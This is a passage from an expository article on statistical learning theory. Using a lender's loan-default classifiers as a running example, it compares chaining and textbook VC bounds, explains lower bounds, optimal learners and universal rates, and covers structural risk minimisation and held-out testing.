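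Zhang then builds covers at finer and finer scales. At level k, each classifier has a representative that disagrees with it on at most a fraction 4^(−k) of the examples. Each classifier's list of mistakes equals a common starting list plus a series of corrections, one for each move to a finer representative.

The corrections at level k have a root-mean-square size of at most 3 × 2^(−k), and the logarithm of their number is at most 16dk. By Massart's lemma, they contribute at most about 17 × 2^(−k) × √k × √(d/n). The number of possible corrections grows very fast with k, but the bound depends on this number only through the square root of its logarithm, which grows like √k, while the size of the corrections halves at each level. The bounds for the first five levels are about 8.5, 6.0, 3.7, 2.1 and 1.2 times √(d/n), and the bounds for all levels add up to about 22.9 times √(d/n). The coefficient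 22.9 does not depend on n, so the bound no longer has a logarithmic factor.

Zhang rounds the sum up, adds 1 for the starting list, and states a bound of 35√(d/n) on the Rademacher average. Adding up the levels exactly would give 24 instead of 35. *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes with applications to information-based complexity* (2015) starts from Haussler's count and a different chaining lemma, and gets a similar constant in its chaining step, about 31.9√d.

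Doubling the Rademacher average gives an expected uniform gap of at most 70√(d/n). It remains to pass from the expected value to a guarantee with high probability. Changing one training example changes the uniform gap by at most 1/n, and a standard inequality for such quantities shows that the gap exceeds its expected value by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

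uniform gap ≤ 70√(d/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This bound has the form c√((d + ln(1/δ))/n) for a constant c, so the confidence term ln(1/δ) is added to d rather than multiplied by it.

The log-free rate also holds for real-valued functions, such as a predicted probability of default. Here d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ instead of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points at which the functions can independently go above or below chosen levels, with a gap of at least γ between the high and low values. In 2025 Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice showed that on the order of d/ε² examples are enough to bring every sample average within Cγ + ε of its true value, for some constant C above 1. On 20 October 2026 Alon and colleagues reduced this error to γ + ε with the same order of examples.

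### Which bound is tighter in practice?

The table shows the margins for the lender's linear rules, with d = 11 and 95% confidence. The single-rule column uses Hoeffding's inequality and assumes that the lender chose the rule before seeing the data.

| Examples (n) | One rule fixed in advance | Textbook bound | Ghost sample of n² | Chaining, constant 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.839 | 0.281 | above 1 |
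| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.301 | 0.102 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.074 |

The chaining bound has a better rate than the textbook bound but a much larger constant. With a million loans it allows a gap of 0.23, more than six times the textbook margin. The textbook bound's logarithm grows so slowly that the margin is 9.1 times √(d/n) at 10,000 examples and still only 11.7 times at ten million. The chaining bound becomes the smaller one only when that multiple reaches 70, at n around 10²⁶⁶. Summing Zhang's levels exactly lowers the crossover to about 10¹²⁵, still far more loans than any lender has.

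Proofs that keep the logarithm can also give quite different bounds. Scott and colleagues state the bound as 8m(n) exp(−nε²/32). This version counts the labellings of n points instead of 2n, which tightens the bound only slightly, but its exponent is a quarter of the size of the one in the 1971 theorem. The lender's margin would be 0.58 with 10,000 loans and 0.071 with a million, roughly double the textbook figures.

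The bound with a logarithm is therefore the practical choice. The chaining result shows that the gap is at most of order √(d/n), with no extra factor that grows with n, so doubling both d and n leaves the main term of the bound unchanged.

### From the gap to the excess error

As with a finite class, ERM's excess error is at most twice the uniform gap, because ERM's choice has the lowest training error and each of the two classifiers compared has a training error within one gap of its true error. An infinite class may have no classifier whose error is exactly L*, but the argument still holds because some classifiers come arbitrarily close. With the textbook bound, the lender's excess error is at most 0.60 with 10,000 loans, 0.21 with 100,000 and 0.072 with a million.

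The factor of 2 is pessimistic because only the gap for ERM's choice, which depends on the data, needs the uniform bound. The argument compares that choice with the best rule in the class. The source of the loans determines the best rule before any sampling, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier covers its gap, even though the lender doesn't know which rule it is. If the lender splits the 5% failure probability equally between the two gaps, the bound on the excess error with 10,000 loans is 0.302 for ERM's choice plus 0.014 for the best rule, or 0.316, about half of the earlier figure.

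Replacing the textbook bound with the chaining bound gives ERM an excess error of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). In the agnostic setting, no learning method can guarantee a better order for every data distribution (Hanneke and Xu, 2025, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*). In the realisable setting, the error shrinks faster, but ERM's worst-case rate contains a logarithmic factor that chaining cannot remove.

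## Is √(d/n) the best possible rate?

The guarantees in the last section are upper limits on error. To show that no method can guarantee a better order than √(d/n) in the agnostic setting, we need a lower bound, a proof that every method has a large error on at least one source of examples. The sources that force this rate have nearly random labels. Faster rates are possible if some classifier in H makes few errors.

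### One nearly fair coin

Suppose that all of the lender's applicants have identical features and the same probability of default, which is either ½ + γ or ½ − γ for some small γ. The lender doesn't know which. It must choose between two rules, "everyone defaults" and "nobody defaults", and the wrong choice has an excess error of 2γ.

Among m past loans, the average number of defaults is either m/2 + γm or m/2 − γm, and the standard deviation is about √m/2. The lender can tell which average is the true one only if γm is at least about √m/2, so m must be at least about 1/(4γ²), which is 100 loans when γ = 0.05. If the lender goes by the majority, it chooses the wrong rule about 31% of the time with 25 loans, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400.

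No other method does better. If a fair coin decides which of the two probabilities is true, the best guess is the one that makes the observed loans more likely, and this always agrees with the majority. Lucien Le Cam developed this kind of argument. Zhang (2019), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, uses it to prove that with ln(1/(16δ))/(8ε²) examples or fewer, any method has an excess error above ε with probability at least δ on one of the two sources. The number of examples needed therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², even if H has only two classifiers.

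### Eleven coins at once

A class with VC dimension d allows d such coins. Suppose the lender's linear rules shatter 11 equally common types of applicant. Each type has its own default probability, either ½ + γ or ½ − γ. Because the class shatters the 11 types, some linear rule gives the likelier answer for every type. This is the best possible rule, with an error of ½ − γ. Each type for which the lender's rule gives the less likely answer adds 2γ/11 to the excess error.

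Loans to one type of applicant carry no information about the other types, so the lender must solve 11 separate coin problems, with about n/11 loans for each. It needs on the order of 1/γ² loans per type, or d/γ² in total. With far fewer loans, it misjudges a sizeable share of the types, and its excess error is a sizeable fraction of γ.

For a given n, the hardest γ is of order √(d/n), because a larger bias is easy to detect and a smaller one adds little error when missed. With 10,000 loans, or about 909 per type, the hardest γ is about 0.0125, so each type defaults with probability 51.25% or 48.75%. The majority outcome is then misleading for about 23% of the types, and the average excess error is 2 × 0.0125 × 0.23, or about 0.0056. In general, the average excess error at the hardest γ is about 0.17√(d/n).

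Assigning one of the two probabilities to each of the 11 types gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sources. ERM predicts the majority label for each type, and no method has a lower excess error averaged over all 2,048 sources. Every method therefore has an average excess error of at least 0.0056 on at least one source.

Zhang proves a version with explicit constants. With d/(1600ε²) examples or fewer, every method has some source on which its excess error is above ε with probability greater than 1/4. The proof compares sources that differ in the likelier answer for a single type, and shows that samples this small are too similar for any method to tell such sources apart reliably. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, quotes a lower bound of √(d/(320n)), which holds with probability at least 1/64. With 10,000 loans, the two lower bounds on excess error are 0.0008 and 0.0019.

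The textbook upper limit on ERM's excess error with 10,000 loans was 0.316, about 56 times the 0.0056 from the coin calculation. The proofs give the same order, √(d/n), but leave a wide range for the constant in front of it.

Which source is hard depends on the method. For any single source, a method that ignores the data and always returns the best rule for that source has no excess error. A lower bound therefore has to cover a collection of sources.

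### Labels without noise

If the labels have no noise, the lender needs to see each type of applicant only once to know its label. But if the class shatters 2n points and the lender sees n examples, the average error is still at least 1/4 for some true rule in the class, as the proof about infinite VC dimension showed.

Sutherland turns this average into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 when that happens and at most 1/8 when it doesn't, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the average is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. So if d is at least 2n, every method has some noiseless source on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

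With d = 11, the theorem covers only samples of five loans or fewer. For larger samples, the hard cases have to be rare. Suppose that ten of the 11 types each occur with probability 1/n and the other type makes up the rest. Each rare type is missing from the n loans about 37% of the time, in which case the lender can only guess its label. The average error is therefore at least 10 × (1/n) × 0.37 × ½, or about 1.8/n. Sutherland proves a similar bound of (d − 1)/(32n), which holds with probability above 1/100. So the lower bound for noiseless labels is of order d/n, which is much smaller than √(d/n) when n is large.

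The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learning methods have the same error on unseen cases if we average over every possible labelling of those cases. Some people read this as a proof that no method is better than any other. Sutherland replies that the world is not uniformly random, and that some hypothesis classes work better than others in practice.

The VC dimension doesn't help identify these better classes. Suppose we reverse every linear rule's answer for applicants whose income is an even number of dollars. The new rules are absurd, but they produce exactly as many labellings as the old ones, so d is still 11.

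### Between the two extremes

Where the rate falls between d/n and √(d/n) depends on the best-in-class error, L*. Suppose that a share p of loans go to borrower types whose outcomes are nearly coin tosses, and that the outcomes of the rest are certain. Then L* is about p/2. About pn of the lender's n loans are of the noisy kind, so its excess error on those types is of order √(d/(pn)). Those types make up a share p of all loans, so the overall excess error is of order p√(d/(pn)) = √(pd/n), which is the same order as √(L*d/n).

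Adding the noiseless term gives a rate of

√(L*d/n) + d/n

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy trace this lower bound to work by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi in the 1990s (*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, 2026). Including the confidence term replaces d with d + ln(1/δ) in both places. The table gives the rate for d = 11, ignoring constants and the confidence term. The 18% row is for the illustrative lender from the first section.

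| Best-in-class error (L*) | 1,000 loans | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, √(d/n) | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.0105 | 0.0033 |
| 18% | 0.055 | 0.015 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.021 | 0.0044 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

With 100,000 loans, the excess error is about nine times smaller when L* is 1% than in the worst case, and about 95 times smaller when L* is zero. The two terms are equal when n = d/L*, which is 1,100 loans for L* = 1%. With fewer loans, the best rule makes fewer than about 11 errors on the sample, and the rate is close to the noiseless rate.

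Even when labels have no noise, the faster rate can fail if the true rule lies outside H. Suppose an applicant's features determine whether they default, but no linear rule matches the pattern. Suppose also that one toss of a slightly biased coin fixes each possible applicant's label permanently. If there are far more possible applicants than loans, the lender almost never sees the same applicant twice, so its data look just like noisy data.

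Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, found when fixed labels reduce the number of examples needed. If no two classifiers in H disagree on more than K points, a method that combines ERM with memorising the training labels needs on the order of K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε examples instead of d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and confidence terms. The lender's linear rules don't meet this condition, because two of them can disagree on infinitely many possible applicants. For such classes, the number of examples needed still grows like 1/ε² for every method.

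### Which methods reach these rates?

In the realisable setting, ERM's error can be of order d ln(n/d)/n, which is larger than d/n by a logarithmic factor. For example, suppose there are 2,000 equally common types of applicant, none of whom ever default, and H contains every rule that answers yes to at most 11 types, so d = 11. After 10,000 loans, the lender has not seen about 13 of the types. A rule that answers yes to 11 of those has no training errors, so ERM may choose it. Its true error is 11/2,000 = 0.0055, which is five times d/n.

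A majority vote can remove the logarithm. The method splits the loans into three equal parts, uses ERM to choose a classifier from each part, and gives the majority answer. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the classifiers are wrong. If the first classifier has a true error of e, the second part of the data contains about en/3 loans that the first classifier gets wrong, and the second classifier fits all of them. The second classifier's error rate on such loans is therefore at most of order d ln(en/d)/(en). The probability that both are wrong is e times this rate, which is at most of order d ln(en/d)/n.

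Since e is at most of order d ln(n/d)/n, the factor ln(n/d) shrinks to about ln ln(n/d). With 100,000 loans, it falls from 9.1 to 2.2.

Hans Simon introduced this argument in 2015 and used votes of more classifiers to reduce the logarithm to a function that grows extremely slowly. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it. His method trains many classifiers on recursively selected, heavily overlapping subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. It was the first method to reach an error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that the simple vote of three classifiers also reaches this order.

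A vote of three linear rules is usually not a linear rule, because its boundary can bend where the three lines or planes cross. Being allowed to return a rule outside H matters because, for some classes, every method that must return a member of H has the extra logarithm in its error, as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) note in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*.

They also proved that a similar penalty applies when L* is small but not zero. For some classes, ERM and every other method that returns a member of H have an excess error of order √(L*d ln(1/L*)/n), which is √ln(1/L*) times the lower bound. This factor is 2.1 when L* is 1% but only 1.3 for the lender, whose L* is 18%, so the lender has little to gain by replacing ERM.

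Hanneke and colleagues avoid the penalty by looking for two classifiers that are nearly the best in the class but often disagree. Exactly one is wrong on each case where they disagree, so a good part of their errors fall there, leaving fewer on the cases where they agree. The method repeats this search on the cases where they agree until the error there is low, then runs ERM separately on those cases and on the rest. If no such pair exists, the near-best classifiers are all similar, and ERM avoids the penalty too.

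This method reaches the optimal rate unless L* is very small, but its bound has an extra term of order (d/n) ln⁵(n/d). With d = 11 and 100,000 loans, that term is 6.9 before multiplying by any constant. For L* = 1%, it exceeds the main term until n reaches about 10¹⁹.

In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues removed the extra term and matched the lower bound at every L*, up to a constant. Their method starts with predicting one missing label when all the others are known. The two possible answers give two complete labellings that differ in one place, and a scheme fixed in advance chooses between them. They prove that some scheme makes at most M + 120√(dM) + 7,202d mistakes in total when each of the n labels is hidden in turn, where M is the fewest training errors made by any classifier in H. The method then averages the predictions from samples of different sizes and uses fresh data to choose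 a cut-off for turning the average into a yes or no.

The constants are too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. With d = 11 and 100,000 loans, the 7,202d term alone allows 79,222 mistakes. Later steps raise the constant in the final bound to 2 × 10⁸. For L* = 1% and 95% confidence, the bound on the excess error falls below 1 only after about 7 × 10¹⁵ loans. The result shows that the rate √(L*d/n) + d/n is achievable, but it doesn't give the lender a tighter bound than the earlier ones.

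*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) builds on this work to prove that on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are also enough for classes of classifiers that leave some cases undecided, such as linear rules that give no answer near their boundary. ERM can fail for these classes.

### The logarithm for linear classifiers

The example with 2,000 types uses an artificial class, but the logarithm can also appear for linear rules, as Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) showed in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*. For linear rules with a constant on k ≥ 2 features, there are noiseless sources on which some rule with no training errors has a true error of order k ln(n/k)/n, with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. So the lender, with 10 features, cannot avoid the logarithm if it is willing to accept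 any linear rule that fits its data.

The exception is lines through the origin in the plane, which are linear rules on two features with no constant. Their VC dimension is 2. Whether such a rule answers yes or no depends only on the direction of a point from the origin, so each rule answers yes on half of a circle. If we turn the true line clockwise, the set of points on which the answer changes keeps growing, and each set contains all the earlier ones. The line has no training errors only until this set reaches the first example. The probability that n examples all miss a set of probability ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nε). Turning anticlockwise adds the same amount, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every line with no training errors has a true error of at most

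ln(2/δ)/n

This bound has no logarithm in n. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 0.0037. The threshold rules in the first section follow the same formula, which is why 74 examples were enough for an error of 0.05.

If the labels are noisy, a small extra factor returns. Kontorovich and Larsen proved that the bound has no logarithm for a group of lines whose true errors are within a factor of two of each other. A guarantee for all lines at once has to cover about log₂ n such groups, which adds a term of order ln ln n. They proved that this term is unavoidable. At n = 100,000, ln ln n is about 2.4.

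### One source, growing data

The hard source in the coin argument changes with the sample size. With 10,000 loans the hardest γ is 0.0125, and with a million it is about 0.00125. A real lender has one source, which doesn't become harder as the lender collects more loans.

Suppose γ is fixed at 0.0125 for the lender's source. ERM's average excess error is 0.0056 with 10,000 loans, the same as in the worst case. With 100,000 loans it is 0.0002, while the worst case is 0.0018. With a million loans it is below 10⁻¹⁵, while the worst case is 0.0006. The excess error falls exponentially for this source, although no bound that holds for all sources can fall faster than √(d/n).

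*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) made this into a general theory. A class has a universal rate R(n) if a single method has excess error of at most C × R(cn) for every source, where the constants C and c may depend on the source. The usual theory requires the same constants for all sources, so its bounds limit only the upper envelope of the learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples. In the realisable setting, each class's best universal rate is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

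A finite class has an exponential rate even with noisy labels. Let Δ be the difference between L* and the next lowest true error in the class. ERM can choose a rule worse than the best only if some rule has a gap of at least Δ/2. The probability of this is at most 2|H| exp(−nΔ²/2) by the finite-class formula. An infinite class may have no such Δ, because it can contain rules whose errors are arbitrarily close to L*.

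Hanneke and Xu (2025) proved that ERM's universal rate in the agnostic setting is exponential if the class is finite, and faster than 1/√n if the class is infinite with finite VC dimension. "Faster than 1/√n" means that for every fixed source, the excess error multiplied by √n tends to zero. The improvement can be arbitrarily small, because for any particular rate faster than 1/√n, some source has an excess error at least that large at infinitely many sample sizes. If the VC dimension is infinite, ERM can be arbitrarily slow. In the realisable setting, Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found four possible rates for ERM: exponential, 1/n, ln(n)/n and arbitrarily slow.

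Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found the best rates that any method can reach in the agnostic setting. Finite classes have an exponential rate. For infinite classes the rate is nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. The nearly exponential rate applies if the class cannot support an endless game of questions. In this game, a questioner names a case, hears yes or no, and chooses the next case based on the answers so far. The class supports the game if the questioner can continue forever and, whatever the answers, some classifier in the class always fits those given so far. Threshold rules on the real line support such a game because the questioner can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold. The lender's linear rules include thresholds on a single feature, so they support it too. Their best universal rate is faster than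 1/√n, and ERM already achieves it.

The VC dimension does not determine which classes have a fast universal rate. Suppose applicants belong to groups of size one, two, three and so on, and each rule answers yes to some members of a single group and no to everyone else. The class shatters every group, so its VC dimension is infinite. But once an applicant gets a yes, the group is known and only finitely many rules remain. The questions therefore cannot go on forever, and the best universal rate is nearly exponential.

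A universal rate is little help in predicting the error at a particular sample size, because its constants depend on the unknown source. For example, the lender's linear rules form an infinite class if their weights are real numbers, and ERM's universal rate is then only "faster than 1/√n". Storing the weights in 64 bits makes the class finite and the rate exponential, although the classifiers are nearly the same. The lender cannot calculate Δ without knowing its source, so it cannot tell when the exponential decline will begin. The √(d/n) bound is pessimistic for most sources, but the lender can calculate it before seeing any data.

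## What does the bound tell you about the accuracy a classifier can reach?

A lender who knows d and n can limit how much worse its classifier is than the best one in the class. It cannot work out the accuracy itself, because that also depends on how good the best one is. The true error of any classifier in H has three parts:

true error = Bayes error + (L* − Bayes error) + excess error

The Bayes error comes from noise in the labels, and no classifier can avoid it. The shortfall of the class, L* − Bayes error, is the extra error the lender accepts by considering only classifiers in H. The excess error arises because the lender has to choose a classifier using a finite sample, and it is the only part that the √(d/n) bound limits.

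Rudin, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, calls the shortfall the approximation error and the excess error the estimation error. She notes that calculating the approximation error usually requires knowledge of the source, while bounding the estimation error does not. Some other authors use "approximation error" to mean all of L*.

### An accuracy ceiling

Suppose one of the lender's ten features is existing debt. One sixth of applicants have almost none, one sixth have a great deal, and the rest have a moderate amount. Applicants at both extremes default 95% of the time, and those in the middle repay 95% of the time. The other nine features are unrelated to debt or default, so the Bayes error is 5%.

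No linear rule can predict default at both extremes and repayment in between. The best one predicts default for one extreme group, say the heavily indebted, and repayment for everyone else. It is wrong on 95% of the applicants with almost no debt and 5% of the others, so L* = 1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 5% = 20%. The shortfall of the class is 15 percentage points.

With 100,000 loans, ERM's excess error is at most 0.21 under the textbook bound, so the lender can be 95% confident of at least 58.9% accuracy. The corresponding figures are 0.072 and 72.8% with a million loans, and 0.025 and 77.5% with ten million. As the number of loans grows, the guaranteed accuracy approaches 80%, which no linear rule can exceed.

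The training error approaches L* from below. The best rule in the class has a training error of L* on average, and ERM picks the rule with the lowest training error, so ERM's training error is on average no higher than L*. In this example it rises towards 20% as the true error falls towards 20%. Once the two nearly meet, more loans of the same kind will not lower the true error much, and the lender needs a different class or better features to improve further.

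### Common misreadings

The bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − L* − c√(d/n), where c is a constant. For d = 11 and n = 10,000 loans, c is about 18 in the textbook bound on ERM's excess error. Leaving out L* and c would give an accuracy of 1 − √(d/n) = 96.7%, which is more than any classifier can reach in the example. L* is zero only in the realisable setting, where the error shrinks faster than √(d/n).

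A finite VC dimension does not imply good accuracy. A class whose only member is the rule "nobody defaults" has VC dimension zero, and with 10,000 loans its gap is at most 0.014 with 95% confidence. Yet in the example the rule is wrong on 35% of applicants. The small gap means only that the rule's error on the 10,000 loans is close to its error on new applicants. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the same distinction in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, where they say that the theory concerns the difference between the two errors, not how low either of them is.

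Learning can also succeed when n is smaller than d. The no-free-lunch theorem shows only that with so few examples every method does badly on some source, and the lender's source may be easy. Suppose the ten features are all yes/no answers and H contains every possible rule, so d = 1,024. Suppose also that the features fully determine the outcome, and that 20 equally common types of applicant make up 90% of the total. With 200 loans, there is a 99.8% chance that all 20 types appear. Any rule that fits all the loans is then wrong on at most 10% of new applicants, although n is only a fifth of d. Sterkenburg and his co-authors note that finite capacity is necessary to guarantee success, but not to succeed.

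The gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose there are 11 equally common types of applicant, and a fair coin decides every outcome. The linear rule that best fits 10,000 loans is wrong on about 48.7% of them and on 50% of new ones. The gap is about 0.013, while the textbook bound is 0.301. When the bound exceeds 1, as it does for small samples, it gives no information about the gap, which can never exceed 1.

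The 95% is a probability over the draw of the sample. It isn't the chance that the lender's finished classifier is within the margin, because after the draw the classifier is either within it or not. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes two ways to use the 95% to draw a conclusion about the finished classifier. In the first, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, we reason that either the two errors are close or something rare has happened, and we dismiss the rare event. In the second, due to Jerzy Neyman, we adopt a policy of acting as if the errors are close, which will be wrong in at most 5% of cases in the long run.

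### Rich classes and poor classes

The lender can raise its 80% ceiling by adding the square of existing debt as an eleventh feature. A linear rule on the 11 features can then predict yes at both extremes, so L* falls to 5% and d rises only to 12. This works because in this example we know which feature to add. A lender who doesn't know might add the squares and pairwise products of all ten features, which gives d = 66. The table shows the accuracy that the textbook bound guarantees for ERM with 95% confidence.

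| Class | d | L* | 100,000 loans | 1 million | 10 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 20% | 58.9% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Linear plus debt squared | 12 | 5% | 73.0% | 87.4% | 92.4% | 95% |
| All squares and products | 66 | 5% | 44.1% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 95% |

The linear class has a better guarantee than the class with all squares and products at 100,000 loans, but a worse one at a million. A richer class has a lower L* but a larger bound on the excess error, and more data shrink only that bound. The lender who knows something about debt gets the best guarantee at every sample size, which fits Rudin's remark that finite data cannot replace knowledge.

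Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, automates the choice between classes. Before seeing the data, the lender lists classes H₁, H₂ and so on, each with a finite VC dimension, and gives each a weight so that the weights add up to at most 1. The failure probability δ is then divided among the classes in proportion to their weights. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in every class has a true error of at most

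training error + penalty for its class

where the penalty is the VC bound for that class at its share of δ. SRM chooses the classifier for which this sum is lowest.

Suppose the lender lists three classes with equal weights: linear rules, rules with squares and products, and rules that also include all cubic terms, for which d = 286. For simplicity, assume that the lowest training error in each class equals that class's L*.

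| Class | Training error | Penalty, 10,000 loans | Sum | Penalty, 1 million | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.303 | 0.503 | 0.036 | 0.236 |
| Squares and products | 0.05 | 0.726 | 0.776 | 0.088 | 0.138 |
| Cubic terms | 0.05 | 1.507 | 1.557 | 0.182 | 0.232 |

SRM picks a linear rule when there are 10,000 loans and a rule with squares and products when there are a million. Considering three classes at once barely raises the penalty, because dividing δ among them changes only a small term inside the logarithm. The list of classes can even be infinite. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, gives the kth class a weight of about 0.61/k² and finds that this adds about √(ln k/n) to the penalty, or 0.015 for the tenth class and 10,000 loans. The search still ends, because from some point on the penalty alone exceeds the lowest sum of training error and penalty found so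 far.

With an infinite list, such as polynomials of every degree, the combined class can have an infinite VC dimension. The number of examples SRM needs then depends on which class contains a good rule. The lender doesn't know which class that is, so it can no longer calculate a sufficient n before collecting data.

A linear rule is a poor choice at 10,000 loans. Ignoring constants, the √(L*d/n) + d/n rate suggests an excess error of about 0.03 for the rule with squares and products, so its true error would be about 8% instead of 20%. SRM rejects this rule because the textbook penalty is so pessimistic. Sutherland warns that minimising a loose bound favours simple classes too much and makes the result depend on how good we are at theoretical analysis.

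She advises trying several classes and comparing the results on separate data. If the lender trains one rule from each of three classes on 8,000 loans and compares them on the other 2,000, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell an 8% error rate from a 20% one.

The idea behind SRM is nevertheless common in practice. Many methods use regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. Sutherland shows that if the lender orders classes of linear rules by the size of their weights, SRM is very close to the standard penalty.

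### Can data show that a class is too poor?

To tell whether a classifier's high error comes from a class that is too limited or a sample that is too small, the lender needs an estimate of L*. The lender can easily get an upper limit by training a classifier from H on half of the loans and testing it on the other half, because every classifier in H has a true error of at least L*. A lower limit is harder to get because it has to hold for every classifier in H, including good ones the lender has not found.

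*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) examines when data can give a useful lower limit on the best error a class can reach, without assumptions about where the data come from. This depends on how many examples the class can fit perfectly.

If no classifier in H fits the n examples perfectly, a positive lower limit always exists. The best rule's training error is probably close to L*, and the lowest training error in the class is no higher. If the lowest training error is t, then with 95% confidence L* is at least

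t − √(2t ln(20)/n)

With 10,000 loans and t = 20%, the lower bound on error is 18.9%, so the lender can be 95% confident that no linear rule is more than 81.1% accurate on its applicants. The formula doesn't contain the VC dimension d.

By contrast, the data can't give a useful lower limit on L* if the class is so rich that it can fit N examples perfectly, where N is far more than n². Suppose we draw N examples from the real source and create a second source that picks at random from these N. Some classifier fits all N, so L* is zero for the second source, and a valid 95% lower limit must be zero there at least 95% of the time. But n examples from the second source look just like n examples from the real one unless the same example comes up twice, which has probability at most n²/(2N). The lower limit must therefore usually be zero for the real source too, however large its L* is. With n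 = 10,000 and N = 10 billion, any valid 95% lower limit is above zero at most 5.5% of the time, and a lender could reach 5% without using the data by reporting an arbitrary positive number one time in twenty.

When d is between n and n², the answer depends on the class. For predictions of numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, Müller and colleagues found that data can give a useful lower limit on the error of the best function in a class whose functions take a fixed number of values, even when that number is close to n². For linear functions, a useful lower limit is generally impossible once there are far more than n features.

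Without assumptions about the source, no method can reliably estimate the Bayes error either, however many examples there are, according to a 1996 result of Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi cited by Müller and colleagues. In the debt example, the lender can discover that 80% is not the limit by finding a better rule. But if it finds none, even in a very rich class, it cannot conclude from the data alone that none exists.

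### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires independent examples. Suppose the lender's 10,000 records are really 1,000 loans that a faulty database has copied ten times each. The copies add no information, so the textbook margin is 0.839, not 0.301. Less extreme dependence, such as several loans to the same family or many loans from one bad year, also widens the margin, but by less. Langford, in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, points out that independent draws from one source are the only assumption users of such a bound cannot check when they apply it.

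The bound holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training examples. In the debt example, the best linear rule predicts repayment for applicants with almost no debt and is wrong on 95% of them. If an advertising campaign increases their share from one sixth to one half, the rule's true error rises from 20% to 50%, and the lender cannot detect this from the training data. The lender can also change the source itself by using the rule to reject applicants, since its later records will then include only the people it accepted. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has raised this as a general objection to the theory, because we use predictions to guide actions, and actions can change the distribution that the predictions were about.

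The lender must also fix the class before seeing the data. Otherwise it could look at the loans, write down a rule that fits them all, and declare that H contains only this rule. The VC dimension and the training error would both be zero and the margin would be 0.014, even if the rule had only memorised the loans. Philosophers call a version of this trick the subfamily problem. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee doesn't apply to this rule, because the guarantee is a probability calculated before sampling, for a class that exists before sampling.

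A milder case is a lender who has 1,000 features and uses the outcomes to pick the ten most promising. The class then includes the linear rules on any ten of the 1,000 features. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten, and with 10,000 loans the union bound over these choices raises the margin from 0.301 to 0.366. This correction is possible only because the lender can list its options. If it keeps inventing new features after looking at the results, it can't count the options and the correction can't be applied.

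The limit on the excess error also assumes that the lender can find the classifier with the lowest training error. When no linear rule fits the data perfectly, finding the one with the fewest training errors is computationally hard, and practical methods such as logistic regression minimise a smoother measure of error instead. The bound on the gap still holds for the rule they return, because it covers every classifier in the class. But the limit on the excess error rises by the difference between that rule's training error and the lowest in the class. If the difference is 3 percentage points, the limit rises by 0.03.

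### Held-out testing

Most practitioners measure accuracy on a held-out test set of labelled examples that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the classifier is fixed before it is tested. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is ±√(ln 40/20,000) = ±0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier is wrong on 20.6% of the test loans, its true error is between 19.2% and 22.0% at that confidence level.

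This margin doesn't depend on d, so it is the same for a linear rule, a sine rule or a rule that memorises its training data. It also holds whether or not the training method minimised the training error. To get an equally small margin from the training error and the textbook bound, the lender would need about 8 million loans. It would still have to assume that the loans are independent and that new applicants come from the same source as the test loans.

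The lender can't also train on the 10,000 test loans, and the margin holds for only one classifier. If the lender compares 1,000 finished classifiers on the test set and keeps the best, the margin grows to 0.023. If it keeps adjusting its classifiers in response to the test results, the guarantee no longer holds, as in the self-improvement loops described in the first section.

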